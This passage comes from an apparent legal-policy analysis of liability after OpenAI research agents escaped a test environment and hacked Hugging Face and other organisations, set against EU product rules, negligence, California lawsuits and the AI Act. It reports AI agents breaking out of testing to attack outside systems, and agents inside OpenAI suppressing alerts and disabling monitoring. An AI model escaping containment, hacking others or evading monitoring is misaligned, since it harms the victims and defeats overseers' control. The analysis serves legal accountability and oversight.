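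The student is an individual, but OpenAI could argue in its defence that it never put the product on the market or into service. OpenAI says the main model behind the intrusion was an internal research model that it never released. The directive treats a product as put into service when a business first uses it in the EU, and a test on American servers would not meet that definition. If a European developer ran the same test on its own servers in Stockholm, the student could argue that the test was the first use. The developer would answer that a business tests a product before using it.

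The student has another argument in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had released that model. OpenAI would probably reply that the version in the test was a different product from the one it sold. According to one of the lawsuits against it, OpenAI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the test. The directive does not settle whether a released model with its safeguards removed is still the released model, so a court would then have to decide.

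The claim could also fail because of the type of damage. If the agents deleted the student's photographs, the cost of recovering them would count as damage, but merely copying the photographs probably would not.

### Under ordinary negligence

That leaves ordinary fault law, where the company's case looks strong. It could point to the 27 June alert, the other missed warnings and the failure to check that the test environment was isolated.

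American lawyers also see negligence as the natural basis for such claims. The legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect civil suits to turn on whether the developer took precautions against foreseeable harm, and they say harm becomes easier to call foreseeable as incidents multiply. OpenAI called the July incident unprecedented, which could help it argue that the harm was unforeseeable. That argument is not very strong for a company that was testing whether its models could hack, and it will be weaker for the next developer. Anthropic has since said that its Claude model also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

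The amount the company recovers would depend on the country. In France it could claim the whole €2 million. In Germany, if the agents altered data on its own servers, it could argue that they had damaged its property. If they only read the data, it might recover nothing because its costs would be purely financial.

The student would have an equally good argument about fault but would have lost perhaps a few hundred euros, too little to justify suing a large American company.

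The negligence case is strong partly because OpenAI was unusually open about what it had done wrong. If a developer published only a two-paragraph statement, the Lyon company would have a log of the intrusion but very little evidence of what had gone wrong in the laboratory.

### The California lawsuits

Two lawsuits in San Francisco are testing arguments about fault against OpenAI, although nobody whom the agents hacked brought either of them.

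Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and computer fraud. LASST says the intrusion forced it to divert resources, and it seeks an injunction against further unauthorised access, not damages. Because the computer fraud law covers people who knowingly gain access, LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew what the agents were doing or were wilfully blind to it, which will be harder to prove than carelessness. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

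LASST also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This helps claimants but falls well short of strict liability, because the developer can still argue that it was careful.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and became a "public nuisance" by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

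Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to make changes and give up profits from the practices he describes. Giving up profits could affect OpenAI's decisions more than a damages award would, because the amount depends on what the company earned rather than on what Hugging Face lost.

### Under strict liability that covers testing

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir in an interview that Kim van Sparrentak and other members of the European Parliament see a gap in protection for the public and European businesses when AI companies' experiments go wrong.

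If a strict liability rule covered such experiments, the Lyon company would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents broke in and what the break-in cost, so the alert of 27 June would be irrelevant. But the rule would need to cover business losses, or the company would be no better off than under the product rules. The company would also need to know whose agents they were. Lopez observes that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI, and Hugging Face at first suspected only that an AI agent was responsible.

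The existing models for strict liability fit the case badly. The Future of Life Institute's bill would probably not apply, because the damage was far from catastrophic. Parliament's 2020 draft would be unlikely to have listed an agent under test as high-risk, but it presumed the operator was at fault for harm caused by unlisted systems. If a test counts as operating a system, OpenAI would have had to prove that it monitored its agents properly, despite the unanswered alert in its records. This presumption would have helped the victim more than anything in the Commission's 2022 text.

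| Rule | The company in Lyon | The student | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn proposal | No disclosure order; presumption of causation unlikely; fault still to prove | Same | Inference from the 2022 draft |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | No claim | Possible only if a released model helped cause the loss and the agents destroyed or corrupted data | Inference from the directive; the Parliament debate supports the point about testing |
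| Ordinary negligence | Probably wins in France; uncertain in Germany | Good claim, too small to pursue | US legal experts and California's complaint support the argument about fault; the rest is inference |
| Strict liability covering testing | Wins if the law covers business losses | Wins, and may not need an expert on OpenAI's conduct | Inference from a proposal without a published text |

### The Commission's inquiry

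Claimants have few options in Europe, but the European Commission can use the AI Act. On 24 August its AI Office sent a first general round of questions to developers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was time for these companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

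In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the intrusions after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. Formal investigations may follow in December or January, although the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

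The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests, so the exemption may cover the incidents. Stanciuc's account cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. The timing could also be disputed, because the developers' duties already applied in July but the Commission's power to fine them did not.

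The duty to report serious incidents is also disputed, because it begins only once a model is on the market and OpenAI says the main model involved never was. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One possible reason is that this intrusion also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, while a later one might involve only unreleased models.

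OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance document for the EU and California, applies to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. If a developer has no duty to report a model's escape from its laboratory, a hacked company may never find out whom to sue, and then neither negligence nor strict liability can help it.

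### What OpenAI changed, and why

In August OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and announced new safeguards, including closer monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold.

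OpenAI's stated reason for the pause had little to do with the courts. It had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under the company's safety framework, which committed it to pausing at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown their urgency (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)).

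OpenAI had other reasons to pause. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) mentions the damage to its reputation, its plans to go public, and the legal uncertainty over a kind of hacking that would be a felony if a person did it. Companies tend to present such changes as voluntary, so OpenAI's own account is not conclusive. Still, the pause came six weeks before LASST sued and three months before California did. The threat of a lawsuit may have contributed, but no judgment or new liability rule forced the change.

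OpenAI then asked California to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing, which would strengthen a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that an expert suspects similar rules would hold back smaller competitors. Both the cost and the effect on competitors are plausible motives, because a company that has already paid for monitoring gains when its rivals have to pay as well.

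The changes did not immediately solve the problem. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### What the withdrawn proposal would have added

The proposal would have changed OpenAI's incentives very little in this case. Suppose the monitored models cost €100 million a year to run, so that monitoring costs €20 million. Suppose also that the proposal raised the Lyon company's chance of winning its €2 million from 60% to 70%. That increase is generous, because probably neither of the proposal's main tools would have applied. The expected damages from one such intrusion would rise by €200,000, so OpenAI would need to expect 100 intrusions a year that monitoring could prevent for this increase alone to cover the cost of monitoring. If each victim lost €100 million, about as much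 as Delangue demanded, two a year would be enough.

A fine could matter far more. For a company with €30 billion in annual sales, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of sales would be €900 million, or 450 times the Lyon company's loss. But a fine depends on the Commission winning the argument about research.

Strict liability would not have added much to what OpenAI would owe for this intrusion, because OpenAI would probably lose a negligence case in France anyway. It would matter more for a developer that had responded to every alert but whose agents still escaped, because that developer would owe nothing under negligence. Damages would still be small compared with the cost of computing unless an intrusion did much more harm.

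The proposal would have mattered more if OpenAI had disputed causation. If it had admitted ignoring the June alert but insisted that the agents would have escaped anyway, a French judge might have found the causal link excessively difficult to prove and presumed it. OpenAI would then have had to show that responding promptly would have made no difference. Hungary's shorter 2024 text would have applied that presumption without any argument about how difficult the link was to prove.

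Even so, the company would first have had to learn about the alert. A right to disclosure that covered systems still in testing would have helped the company more than either version of the presumption. That right would also have given OpenAI a stronger reason to act on the alert in June, because a court might later read it.
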